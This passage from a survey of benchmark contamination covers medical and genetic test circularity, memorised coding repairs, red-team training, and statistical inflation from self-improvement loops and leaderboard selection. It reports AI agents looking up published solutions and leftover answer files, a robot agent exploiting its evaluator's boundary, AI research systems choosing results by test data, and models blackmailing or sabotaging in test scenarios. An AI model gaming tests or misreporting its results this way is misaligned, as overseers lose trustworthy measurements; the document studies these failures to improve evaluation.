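Ahmed and colleagues followed 6,503 published cases through six releases of HPO, from October 2021 to June 2026. For 3,288 of them, from 621 publications, they could identify the release that first cited the patient's report. Before running any tests, they set aside a random quarter of these publications (154, containing 991 cases) for the final evaluation.

Each case was tested four times with the same symptoms. The tests used the last release before HPO cited the report and the first release that cited it, each with and without the entries that cite the report. A case's score was 1 divided by the rank of the correct disease (1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.1 for tenth), or 0 if the disease was missing from the ranking. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores, with equal weight for each publication.

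| | Before HPO cited the report | After HPO cited the report |
|---|---|---|
| With all entries | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Without entries that cite the report | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The two scores in the "before" column are the same because the earlier release had no entries from the report to remove. In the later release, the report's evidence helped in 974 of the 991 cases and made no difference in the other 17. Two other ranking programs also depended on the reports.

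HPO was growing for other reasons too, so Ahmed and colleagues ran several controls:

- Cases whose reports HPO did not start to cite in the same period improved by only 0.002, compared with 0.582 for the cases whose reports it did.
- Removing the report's entries from the correct disease's profile reproduced almost the whole effect. Removing them from competing diseases' profiles had almost none.
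- Real symptoms from the reports helped far more than artificial additions that matched them in number, rarity and organ system.

#### Why the score fell below its starting point

Without the report's evidence, the program scored 0.05 in the later release, compared with its original 0.26. Deleting the report's entries doesn't restore the earlier release, because competing diseases had gained entries in the meantime and the weights of symptoms had changed. The deletion also removes every entry that cites the report, even if another publication supports it, so a symptom that was in the profile all along disappears if curators later added the report as a second source. The correct disease can therefore end up with less evidence than it had in the earlier release.

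This matters for the study's main result, a net effect of 0.79. Since the two "before" scores are equal, that figure is the difference between 0.84 and 0.05, and it partly reflects the removal of evidence that other publications also supported. The rise of 0.58 better shows how much a test score can gain when a patient's report enters the knowledge base. When Ahmed and colleagues removed only entries that cited no other source, the net effect was 0.37, but they used a smaller set of 868 cases, so the figures are not directly comparable.

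The score of 0.26 comes closest to a new patient's situation, in which HPO contains evidence from other patients but no report about that one. The scores of 0.84 and 0.05 don't indicate how well the program would serve such a patient. The sample includes only cases whose reports HPO later cited, so scores and effects may differ in other medical benchmarks.

Doctors found and published these cases, and the ranking programs did not help choose them, so the experiment isolates the effect of published findings returning as reference knowledge. A system tested on its own published discoveries could benefit from this effect as well as from the missing cases and the skewed mix.

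Findings also spread between knowledge bases. HPO's 2021 release contained 35.5% of 9,722 published links between a disease and a symptom. More than half of these also appeared in PrimeKG or OpenBioLink, two biomedical databases that partly reuse HPO, while only 5% of the links missing from HPO did. Removing a report from one database may therefore leave copies of its evidence in others, and agreement between the databases is not independent confirmation.

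### Genetic variants in both the training data and the test

Programs that predict whether a genetic variant causes disease often learn from variants that laboratories have already classified. In 2015, Grimm and colleagues described two ways in which this can inflate test scores, summarised by Livesey and Marsh (2022), in *Interpreting protein variant effects with computational predictors and deep mutational scanning*:

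- **Type 1 circularity:** the same variants appear in the training data and the test.
- **Type 2 circularity:** the training data and the test contain different variants of the same genes, and most known variants of each gene have the same label.

For an example of type 2, suppose 95 of the 100 known variants of a gene are harmful. A developer trains a program on half of them and tests it on the other half. If the program learns only to label every variant of this gene harmful, it will get about 95% right. The same rule would get only 50% right on a gene with equal numbers of harmful and harmless variants.

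Grimm and colleagues provided two test sets of protein variants, which *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* later used. In the first set, each protein has only harmful or only harmless variants, and in the second, each protein has both. A program that does much better on the first set has probably learned which proteins are usually linked to disease rather than which variants are harmful.

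A list of software faults could have the same weakness. If a pipeline finds ten faults in one file and a developer splits them between the training data and the test, a model can learn that the file is faulty without learning to recognise the faults.

Qorri, Takács and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, measured type 1 circularity in seven programs. They used one set of 404 variants that excluded all of the programs' training data, and another of 1,053 variants that overlapped with it to varying degrees.

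| Median of the seven programs | No overlap with training data | Some overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect) | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen harmful variant a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The overlap also moved a program named PMut from third to first in the ranking by Matthews coefficient. But the two sets contain different variants, so some of the increase could be due to easier cases. Qorri and colleagues left SIFT, an older program, out of this comparison. Its training data didn't overlap with either set, so running it on both would have helped to show how much of the increase came from easier cases.

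Overlap can also be indirect. Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues (2026), in *From conservation scores to language models*, reviewed 174 prediction programs and found that about 30% use the score of at least one other program that learned from classified variants. Even if the developers of such a program remove every test variant from their own training data, the program whose score they use may have already learned from those variants.

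### Repairs that coding models remember

Language models are trained on public text, which includes many of the repaired programs that benchmark builders use. In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found the flawed tests described earlier and also looked for signs that models had been trained on the solutions.

The company first noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task concerned Django, a set of tools for building websites. Its tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2's reasoning included the information that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them without using memorized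 information.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. It gave GPT-5 the solution and 15 turns to try different ways of getting the model to reveal it. One AI judge rated how much the model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

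The published examples vary in strength as evidence of memorisation. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and wrote out the repair, including a new rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the repair had deleted those lines, so they were also in the old code that every model receives with the task. This is good evidence that Opus had memorised part of the project, but weaker evidence that it had memorised the repair.

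OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the tests required but were missing from the description. A model that doesn't remember such a task has almost no chance of solving it, so r is close to zero and remembering the answer adds almost a full point.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) estimates how common this is. The researchers gave each model a task's identifier and a few pieces of the problem description, but no code. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified showed signs of leakage. For more than 18%, the model could recall parts of the actual repair or its tests. The 18% figure is safer because the 65% includes weaker signs, such as naming the right file, which an engineer familiar with the project might guess from the description. If a model remembers 18% of the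 repairs and could solve 70% of the tasks without such memory, the formula gives a score of 75.4%, 5.4 points too high.

Newer models differ widely in how much existing code they reproduce. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents built whole programs from specifications, each based on an existing public project. The researchers split the new code into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens (short pieces of code such as names and symbols) and measured what share also occurred in the original. For three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, this share exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and Fable 5 reached 98% on one. Eight other models never exceeded 50%. Programmers often write routine code in similar ways, but that hardly explains an overlap of 98%.

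*SWE Atlas* (2026) found no such copying when it compared agents' successful solutions with the originals on tasks that involved reorganising code or writing tests. The researchers note that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember the idea behind a change and express it in different code. They report that Anthropic now screens three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaves the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

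The answer to a recent case can also appear in older material. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 580 code projects created in late 2023, after the reported end of three models' training data. For each model, it flagged between 68 and 82 projects as probably memorised. The test used a 5% significance level, so about 29 would be flagged by chance even if nothing had leaked. The researchers attribute the remaining leakage to new projects' frequent reuse of older code and documentation.

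### Answers that an agent can look up

An agent with internet access may look up an answer instead of remembering it. CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real setting a test is meant to imitate. In 2025, CAISI used a language model to search the records of its past tests for such cases, and people checked each successful one.

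It found several ways in which answers had leaked:

- **Published solutions:** Cybench consists of hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the goal is to find a secret string of text. Competitors had posted explanations online. GPT-5 succeeded by looking up an answer three times, and an older OpenAI model, o3, did so once.
- **Newer versions of a program:** CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. In two cases, o3 used it to read a later version of the code in which the developers had already repaired the fault.
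- **Leftover files:** Someone had accidentally left the answer to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, and agents discovered it.

These successes were too rare to change the scores much. SWE-bench Verified, for example, had two in 498 tasks. But CAISI's search may have missed some, and it found many more failed attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways. The models also date from 2025, and later agents may be better at finding answers.

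Testing a model only on cases newer than its training data does not prevent this kind of leak. No existing model can have seen a newly discovered fault in training, but an agent may be able to read the report once it is published.

Some tests should let the agent look things up. An agent that applies known repairs to old software, for example, should be free to search for them. But if a test is meant to measure how well the agent handles new faults, a published repair gives it help it wouldn't have in actual use.

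### Training on collected failures

Developers also feed findings back into training on purpose. When testers collect prompts that make a model misbehave, developers can train the next version to respond better to them.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on its models of that name, describes an automated system that Google uses to create both training and evaluation sets. One group of Gemini models attacks the model under test, and other Gemini models judge its responses. The attackers use the judges' scores to improve their attacks. The system produces thousands of useful examples an hour.

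| Model | Unhelpful responses | Responses that broke the rules on dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.6% | 26.9% |

Falling rates could mean the newer models are safer in general, or that they have learned to handle the kinds of prompts Gemini attackers tend to write. Google has some evidence of general improvement. A separate team, which tests each model with prompts hidden from the developers, also found fewer violations of content rules in most formats, such as text and images. Google gives no figures for this result.

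#### Two models with the same test score

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training on cases like the test with training on quite different material. The test placed an AI agent in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

Anthropic had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that avoided the misbehaviour. It also tried responses that explained the ethical reasons more fully. A third set of training data showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own, and included none of the similar scenarios.

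| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test, with fuller reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test, with fuller reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

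The test does not distinguish the two models in the last two rows. But in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios like the test, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training.

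Kutasov and colleagues think it is reasonable to fix a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, by training on cases like those in the test. They warn that doing this for a broader problem makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Searching the training data for copies of the test would not have revealed this kind of training, because the training scenarios were new and the models had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the test.

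### A shared list of features

Training data and a test can also be linked through the way a test is scored. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, found this while training a language model on Korean dialects. The licence for the real dialect data forbids sharing it, so Han wrote rules that turn standard Korean into artificial dialect. The aim was to find out how much of the benefit of real data the artificial data could provide:

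recovery = (score with artificial data − original score) / (score with real data − original score)

One measure counted typical dialect words in the model's sentences. The original model scored 0.0337, the model trained on artificial data 0.1329 and the model trained on real data 0.1412, so artificial data recovered 92% of the gain from real data. On a similar measure of whether the words belonged to the right region, recovery was 119%, meaning the model trained on artificial data scored higher than the one trained on real data. But when Han compared the model's sentences with ones from real dialect speakers, recovery was 72%.

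The first two measures relied on a list of dialect words, and the rules for generating the training data could produce every word on it. No test sentence had leaked, because Han had compiled the list from other text. The model scored well because its training had focused on the words the scoring program counted.

To test this explanation, Han withheld 20% of the dialect words from the rules and created a new training set of the same size. Han then counted only the withheld words in the two measures based on the list.

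| Recovery | Rules could produce the scored words | Rules could not produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Use of dialect words | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Words from the right region | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Understanding dialect | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying a speaker's region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Similarity to real dialect sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

Recovery collapsed on the two measures that used the list and rose slightly on the other three. The model rarely produced dialect words it hadn't learned from the rules. The original list could not reveal this weakness, and a high score on it was poor evidence of broader skill.

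Han also kept a trained model's output the same and changed only the scoring list. When the rules could produce none of the listed words, median recovery was −55%, meaning the model scored below the original. Median recovery rose to 33% when the rules could produce half of the words and to 85% when they could produce all of them. The −55% figure is very uncertain because results varied widely between lists, but those results did not overlap with the results for lists the rules could produce in full.

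The main comparison is limited because it used single training runs, about a third of the source sentences differed between the two training sets, and no people judged the results. Still, a second artificial data set gave almost the same low scores, and repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed by only a few points, compared with drops of 76 and 84 points in the main comparison.

An automated search for model failures could have the same weakness. At Google, the same policy guidelines help direct both the attackers and the judges. If the guidelines omit a kind of harm, the attackers may not look for it and the judges may not count it, even if every prompt in the test is new. Google also draws on current topics and past incidents, which may bring in harms that the guidelines omit.

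## Repeated rounds of discovery, selection and testing

A test set can influence a system even if nobody trains on its cases, because developers use the scores to decide which version to keep. The process often runs in a loop:

1. Developers, or an AI agent working for them, change the system's prompt, tools or training.
2. They score the new version on the test set.
3. They keep it if it beats the current version, and otherwise discard it.
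4. They may add newly found cases to the set, and then start again.

Every score is partly luck, so a version that scores higher isn't always better.

### Gains without improvement

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what such a loop reports if none of the changes helps. In their model, the initial system and N new versions all have the same true ability. Each score is that ability plus a random error. The errors are independent and have the same distribution, and the loop accepts any version that beats the current one. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of σ, the expected results are:

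changes accepted = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

apparent gain = σ × m

gain in an independent audit = 0

Here m is the average highest value among N + 1 random draws from a standard normal distribution. The first formula holds because the loop accepts a version only if its score is the highest so far, and the tenth of ten equally good systems has a 1 in 10 chance of scoring highest. The second holds because the loop ends with the highest score of all. An audit on new tasks shows no gain because the luck that got a version accepted does not carry over to those tasks.

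Suppose the initial system and 99 new versions all have a true ability of 50%, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. For 100 systems, m is 2.51, so the final version scores about 55% on average. The developers see a gain of about 5 points from about four apparently successful changes, although the system has not improved.

| New versions tried | Changes accepted | Apparent gain | Gain in an independent audit |
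|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.1 points | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 999 | 6.5 | 6.5 points | 0 |

An error of 2 points is normal for a test of about 600 tasks that a system passes half the time. With 95 cases, the size of AISLE's benchmark, the error would be about 5 points, and 99 useless changes would produce an apparent gain of about 13 points. The cause is the same as in regression to the mean, but here luck affects which versions developers keep rather than which prompts they collect.

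In real loops, unlike in this model, versions that take the same test share some of their luck, because the test set may happen to suit all of them. Shared luck doesn't help one version beat another. If half of the variance in the errors is shared, the apparent gain in the example falls from 5.0 to 3.5 points. If the errors are identical, the loop accepts nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reference point and not as a limit on the error. The audit also needs a grader that doesn't share the mistakes of the one that guided the loop.

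### How researchers check self-improving systems

To count how often researchers carry out such audits, Chen and colleagues also searched for papers on recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement is supposed to help a system make further ones. They found 173 papers posted up to 17 October 2026. In 114 of these, researchers had run and tested a loop, and 90 of those 114 papers described the researchers' own system as recursively self-improving.

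| What the 90 studies report | Share |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided the loop | 90% |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in any selection | 60% |
| A comparison with another method at an equal budget | 37% |
| An audit of at least two complete runs of the loop | 22% |
| A control with, for example, random acceptance of changes | 19% |

The 60% is probably too high, because an AI assistant did most of the coding and credited studies with independent evaluation too readily. People checked a random sample that included 22 of the 90 studies. Of those 22, 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% audited repeated runs. Repeated runs matter because an audit of one final system can show that it is good, but not that the same procedure would produce another good one.

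Only 10 of the 90 studies report both the loop's own score and an independent score for the same rounds. The two can differ widely. In one project that Chen and colleagues describe, a coding agent rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its development, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so luck isn't the only possible explanation for the gap. Another project gives more direct evidence that selection favors candidates with lucky scores. Its researchers reran 23 of their best candidates, and 19 had originally scored higher than their average in the reruns.

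A loop can also learn to exploit its test. A robot-control agent kept passing the tests for accepting changes but never completed the target task in 123 rounds. It had learned to stop exactly on the edge of the zone that its evaluator counted as reaching the object. These documented failures are not a random sample, so they don't show how often such loops fail.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

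In the model above, the new versions don't depend on earlier scores. Developers who do learn from the scores can produce much larger false gains.

Suppose a competition has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers. The best set will score about 54%. The entrant can do better by reversing every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then choosing the most common answer to each question across all 100 sets. This combined set will score about 60%. With 1,000 random sets, the best one would score about 55% and the combination about 79%. On new questions, all of these methods would score about 50%.

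In 2015, two groups proposed ways to reuse a test set without this problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, put an algorithm named Thresholdout between the developers and the held-out data. It compares a system's results on the training data and the held-out data. If the results are close, the developers learn only that. If they differ, the developers receive a deliberately inexact score. As long as most systems don't overfit (adapt to quirks of the particular data), the developers learn very little about the held-out cases and can keep using them.

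Brief feedback is safer because it limits how many different systems developers could build in response to it. If they have received k yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and so at most 2ᵏ possible systems. If each of these has a probability of at most β of getting a misleading score, the probability that any of them does is at most 2ᵏβ. Exact scores allow far more possible sequences, so the guarantee is much weaker.

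*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a similar idea to competitions. Its leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise shows the old score. The entrant with random answers would mostly see the same number and couldn't tell which sets of answers were slightly better than average. For k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder's worst-case error grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's grows with √k. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, the ordinary leaderboard used by the competition company Kaggle quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On real entries to one Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards hardly differed, because little overfitting had occurred.

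### Why heavily used benchmarks held up

That last result turned out to be typical. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the ranking of the ImageNet models as remarkably consistent. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which examines automated searches for a model's best settings, reports no such harm in about 60% of them.

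One possible reason is that competing models make similar predictions, which leaves fewer chances for luck than their number suggests. Another is that developers mostly choose among a few familiar methods, and this choice can't encode many quirks of a test set. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested the second explanation with AI agents. The agents developed models for eight datasets and could see their scores on validation data but not the data itself. Each time an agent reached a new best score, a fresh agent received the training data and a description of the method of at most 32 tokens. The fresh agent's model matched the original to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases. In a separate experiment, agents that learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

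Bertran and colleagues got the agents to overfit by giving them direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

This evidence is only partly reassuring about tests built from discovered cases. The validation sets contained at least 5,000 examples, enough to keep the random error in an accuracy score below about 0.7 percentage points. Most sets of discovered faults are far smaller. The datasets also stayed fixed, and the systems being tested had not helped choose their examples.

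### A stricter rule for accepting changes

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose a method named REUSE that limits the chance of accepting even one useless change in a whole run. It tells the agent that proposes changes only which one it accepted, if any. To compare two versions, it looks at the tasks on which exactly one of them succeeds, and calculates how often an equally good new version would win at least that many by chance. That probability has to fall below a threshold based on:

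error budget per comparison = αwv / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹)

Here α is the permitted risk for the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of changes accepted so far and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p acceptances could have fallen in the earlier rounds. The weights w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) divide the risk across rounds and numbers of acceptances, so the budgets for all possible histories add up to at most α.

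With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, the budget is 0.16% in the first round. In round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a late change needs overwhelming evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest cover on a piece of land. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the run 30 times for each method. They counted an acceptance as false if the new version did no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. These are the results with a reused test set of 2,000 examples:

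| Method | Changes accepted per run | Share of accepted changes that were false | Real gain | Overstatement of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the best candidate if it scores higher | 13.0 | 19% | 7.0 points | 0.43 points |
| Keep a group of the best versions and develop those | 14.3 | 21% | 6.7 points | 0.47 points |
| Divide the error budget equally among all comparisons | 1.3 | 0% | 2.4 points | 0.21 points |
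| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.0 points | 0.05 points |

Accepting the best candidate led to a final program as good as the one from REUSE. The false acceptances mainly made the record less accurate, since about one in five reported improvements was not real. The reported final gain was less than half a point too high, which fits the finding that reuse often does little harm on large sets. The experiment covers only one fairly simple task.

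REUSE would be hard to apply to a small set of discovered faults. Suppose two versions differ on 10 of 100 cases and the new one wins all ten. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.10%. REUSE also uses part of its budget to estimate the size of the gain. If that part is half, the threshold for the first round is 0.08%, so REUSE would reject the new version. Its guarantee also requires a fixed test set, drawn at random and independently of the initial system. A set of cases the system found itself doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a set that grows as the system finds more.

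### When new cases join the set

Adding cases changes what a score measures. Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 cases, and the developers add 25 new cases that it fails. The score drops from 80% to 64%, although the system hasn't changed. The developers then repair 20 of the new failures, and the score returns to 80%. The 16-point rise reflects progress on the added cases, but it doesn't show whether the system will do better on cases nobody has collected.

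*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) suggests that it may not. The researchers gave agents tasks, such as online shopping and simulated household chores, that the underlying model had failed three times in a row. The agents drew lessons from their failures without seeing the correct answers or any score. They solved some of the tasks when they retried them, but on new tasks they improved little and sometimes got worse, even in a longer experiment with 800 tasks. Wrong lessons were only part of the problem, because even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified as correct, the agents did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons in four of five comparisons. Learning from successes helped more than learning from failures.

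Results were better but uneven when agents received feedback on every task. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied three self-improvement methods to each of six games.

| Test after self-improvement | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|
| Tasks the agent had already played | 10 of 18 |
| New tasks at the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
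| Another game that needs the same main skill | 9 of 18 |

In this experiment, replaying old tasks would have made the methods look less successful than they were on new ones. Testing on old cases can therefore make methods look either worse or better than they are on new ones.

#### A benchmark that grew with its agents

Changing the cases can still help a system learn. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents that write mathematical proofs change their own tools and working methods. A separate program, Lean, checked every proof, so the agents could not influence which answers counted as correct.

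The benchmark contained 76 problems at three levels of difficulty. Whenever the best agent in a generation solved more than 30% of them, an automatic procedure replaced up to six problems that every agent in that generation had solved. The replacements came from the same level, or from the next level if the best agent had solved at least 70% of the current level. In a second run, the 76 problems stayed the same. Both runs lasted 15 generations. Li and colleagues then tested selected agents on 244 held-out problems.

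| Agent | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|
| Initial agent | 12.7% |
| Best agent tested from the fixed benchmark | 32.0% |
| Best agent tested from the changing benchmark | 45.1% |

Li and colleagues argue that the agents stopped improving on the fixed benchmark once they had solved the problems within their reach. The comparison slightly favours the changing benchmark, because the researchers tested nine agents from that run and only two from the other. With 244 problems, taking the best of nine equally good agents instead of the best of two would add about 3 points, far less than the 13-point gap. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers ran each version only once. The agents on the changing benchmark also saw more problems, which may have helped them as much as the rising difficulty did.

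Scores on the changing benchmark could not have shown this improvement, because the problems kept getting harder. Li and colleagues tried to correct for that by rerunning the best agent after each change. If its score fell from 40% to 32%, for example, they would multiply all later scores by 40/32, or 1.25. But the new problems may be harder for that agent than for others. Another agent might fall only from 40% to 36%, and the correction would then raise its score to 45%, an apparent gain of 5 points even though the agent had not changed. Such errors also accumulate, because each correction multiplies the previous ones. By the last generation, the combined factor had reached 3.17.

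The held-out results did not rise steadily either. An agent from generation 9 solved 11.9% of the held-out problems, slightly fewer than the initial agent. A growing benchmark can thus be good for training even if its scores are a poor measure of progress. The fixed set of 244 problems was needed to measure how much the agents had learned.

### Picking the winner after the test

Selection can inflate a score even if nobody changes a system in response to the test. The top model on a leaderboard is likely to have been lucky as well as good, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate its size from the results of every model on every task:

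1. They draw a smaller number of tasks at random, allowing repeats. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they draw 268.
2. They rank all the models on the drawn tasks.
3. They measure how much better the top model did on those tasks than on the full set.
4. They repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences, and scale the result down to allow for the larger size of the full set.

On SWE-bench Verified, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%. The correction lowers this to 78.3%, and the test can't reliably separate the 13 models in the leading group. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

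Xu and colleagues checked the method by choosing the winner on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. On average, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. If all 173 models on SWE-bench Verified had been equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would have been about 5 points too high. The actual correction is much smaller because the models differ in ability and tend to fail the same tasks. It corrects only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for errors from memorised solutions or flawed tests.

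It also covers only the models on the leaderboard, not the versions that developers tried and discarded. AI systems that do research can make such choices without anyone noticing. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that run experiments and write papers about them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They had each system choose among five sets of results, which ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed the ranking on the test data alone, so that the set with the best training and validation results had the worst test results. A system that ignored the test data would have made the same choices after the reversal.

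| Choice in 200 trials | Original results | Test results reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 chose the worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

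Both systems clearly chose by test results, and The AI Scientist v2 did so more strongly. In the researchers' other experiments, neither system had trained on the test data, so a search for that kind of leak would have missed the problem.

Readers of the finished paper would probably miss it too. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the paper, it detected 32% of the cases in which a system had selected results in this way. When they also gave it the logs and code, it detected 67%, and its false alarm rate rose only from 25% to 27%. The logs help because they show how many versions the system tried, and the size of a false gain depends on that number.

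## Keeping test cases separate from the system

Benchmark maintainers can separate test cases from the system being tested in five ways. Each blocks a different kind of influence, so a carefully designed benchmark needs several.

| Separation by | What the maintainer does | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Leaves out cases that only the system or its relatives found | Inflated recall and the system's own skew | Other finders' skew, leaked answers |
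| Source document | Removes the report of a case from the databases the system uses | Answers in reference knowledge | Copies elsewhere, answers learned in training |
| Date | Uses only cases published after the system's training data ends | Answers in training data | Answers on the web, the system's own recent finds |
| Secrecy | Hides the cases or answers until the test | Leaks, and tuning to the cases | Wrong answers, the system's own finds |
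| Confirming party | Has people or unrelated tools decide the answers | The system's mistakes in the reference answers | Missing cases, a skewed mix |

### Separation by finder

The most direct method is to leave out the cases the system found itself, but the maintainer has to choose carefully which ones to leave out. The table uses the earlier example of a program with 1,000 faults, where the system found 300 and people found 200, with 60 found by both. A related system and an independent rival also found 300 each, and 240 of the related system's faults were ones the original system had found too.

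| Reference list | Faults listed | System | Relative | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All finds by people and the system | 440 | 68% | 57% | 30% |
| Without faults that only the system found | 200 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Without any fault the system found | 140 | 0% | 9% | 30% |

The second row is correct for all three. In the third, the maintainer has also removed the 60 faults that people found independently, so the list contains only faults the system missed.

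To get the second row, the maintainer needs to know everyone who found each fault, not just the first finder. That information may not exist if the system searches first and its findings are published, because other people then have no reason to look for the same faults. Independent finders therefore have to search before they see one another's results.

A system's relatives cause a further problem if they contribute cases. Suppose the maintainer adds a relative's finds to the list and counts the relative as an independent finder. Most of the faults that only the system had found now seem to have a second finder, so they stay on the list, and the system's recall is 57% instead of 30%. The maintainer can avoid this by treating the two systems as one finder. Nelson and colleagues grouped search systems by embedding model in their leave-one-family-out experiment, but checking for a shared component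 or manufacturer is not always enough. In *PROBE*, models from different companies found many of the same bugs, so maintainers should also check how much the systems' finds overlap.

#### Mixing many finders

If no neutral finder exists, a maintainer can combine cases from many finders so that none dominates. Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) did this in *FirmReBugger* for fuzzers that test firmware, the software built into devices such as thermostats and drones. They examined 50 programs from nine earlier works and kept 30 with confirmed bugs that were not too easy to trigger. They then added three large programs with 15 new bugs, for a total of 187 bugs.

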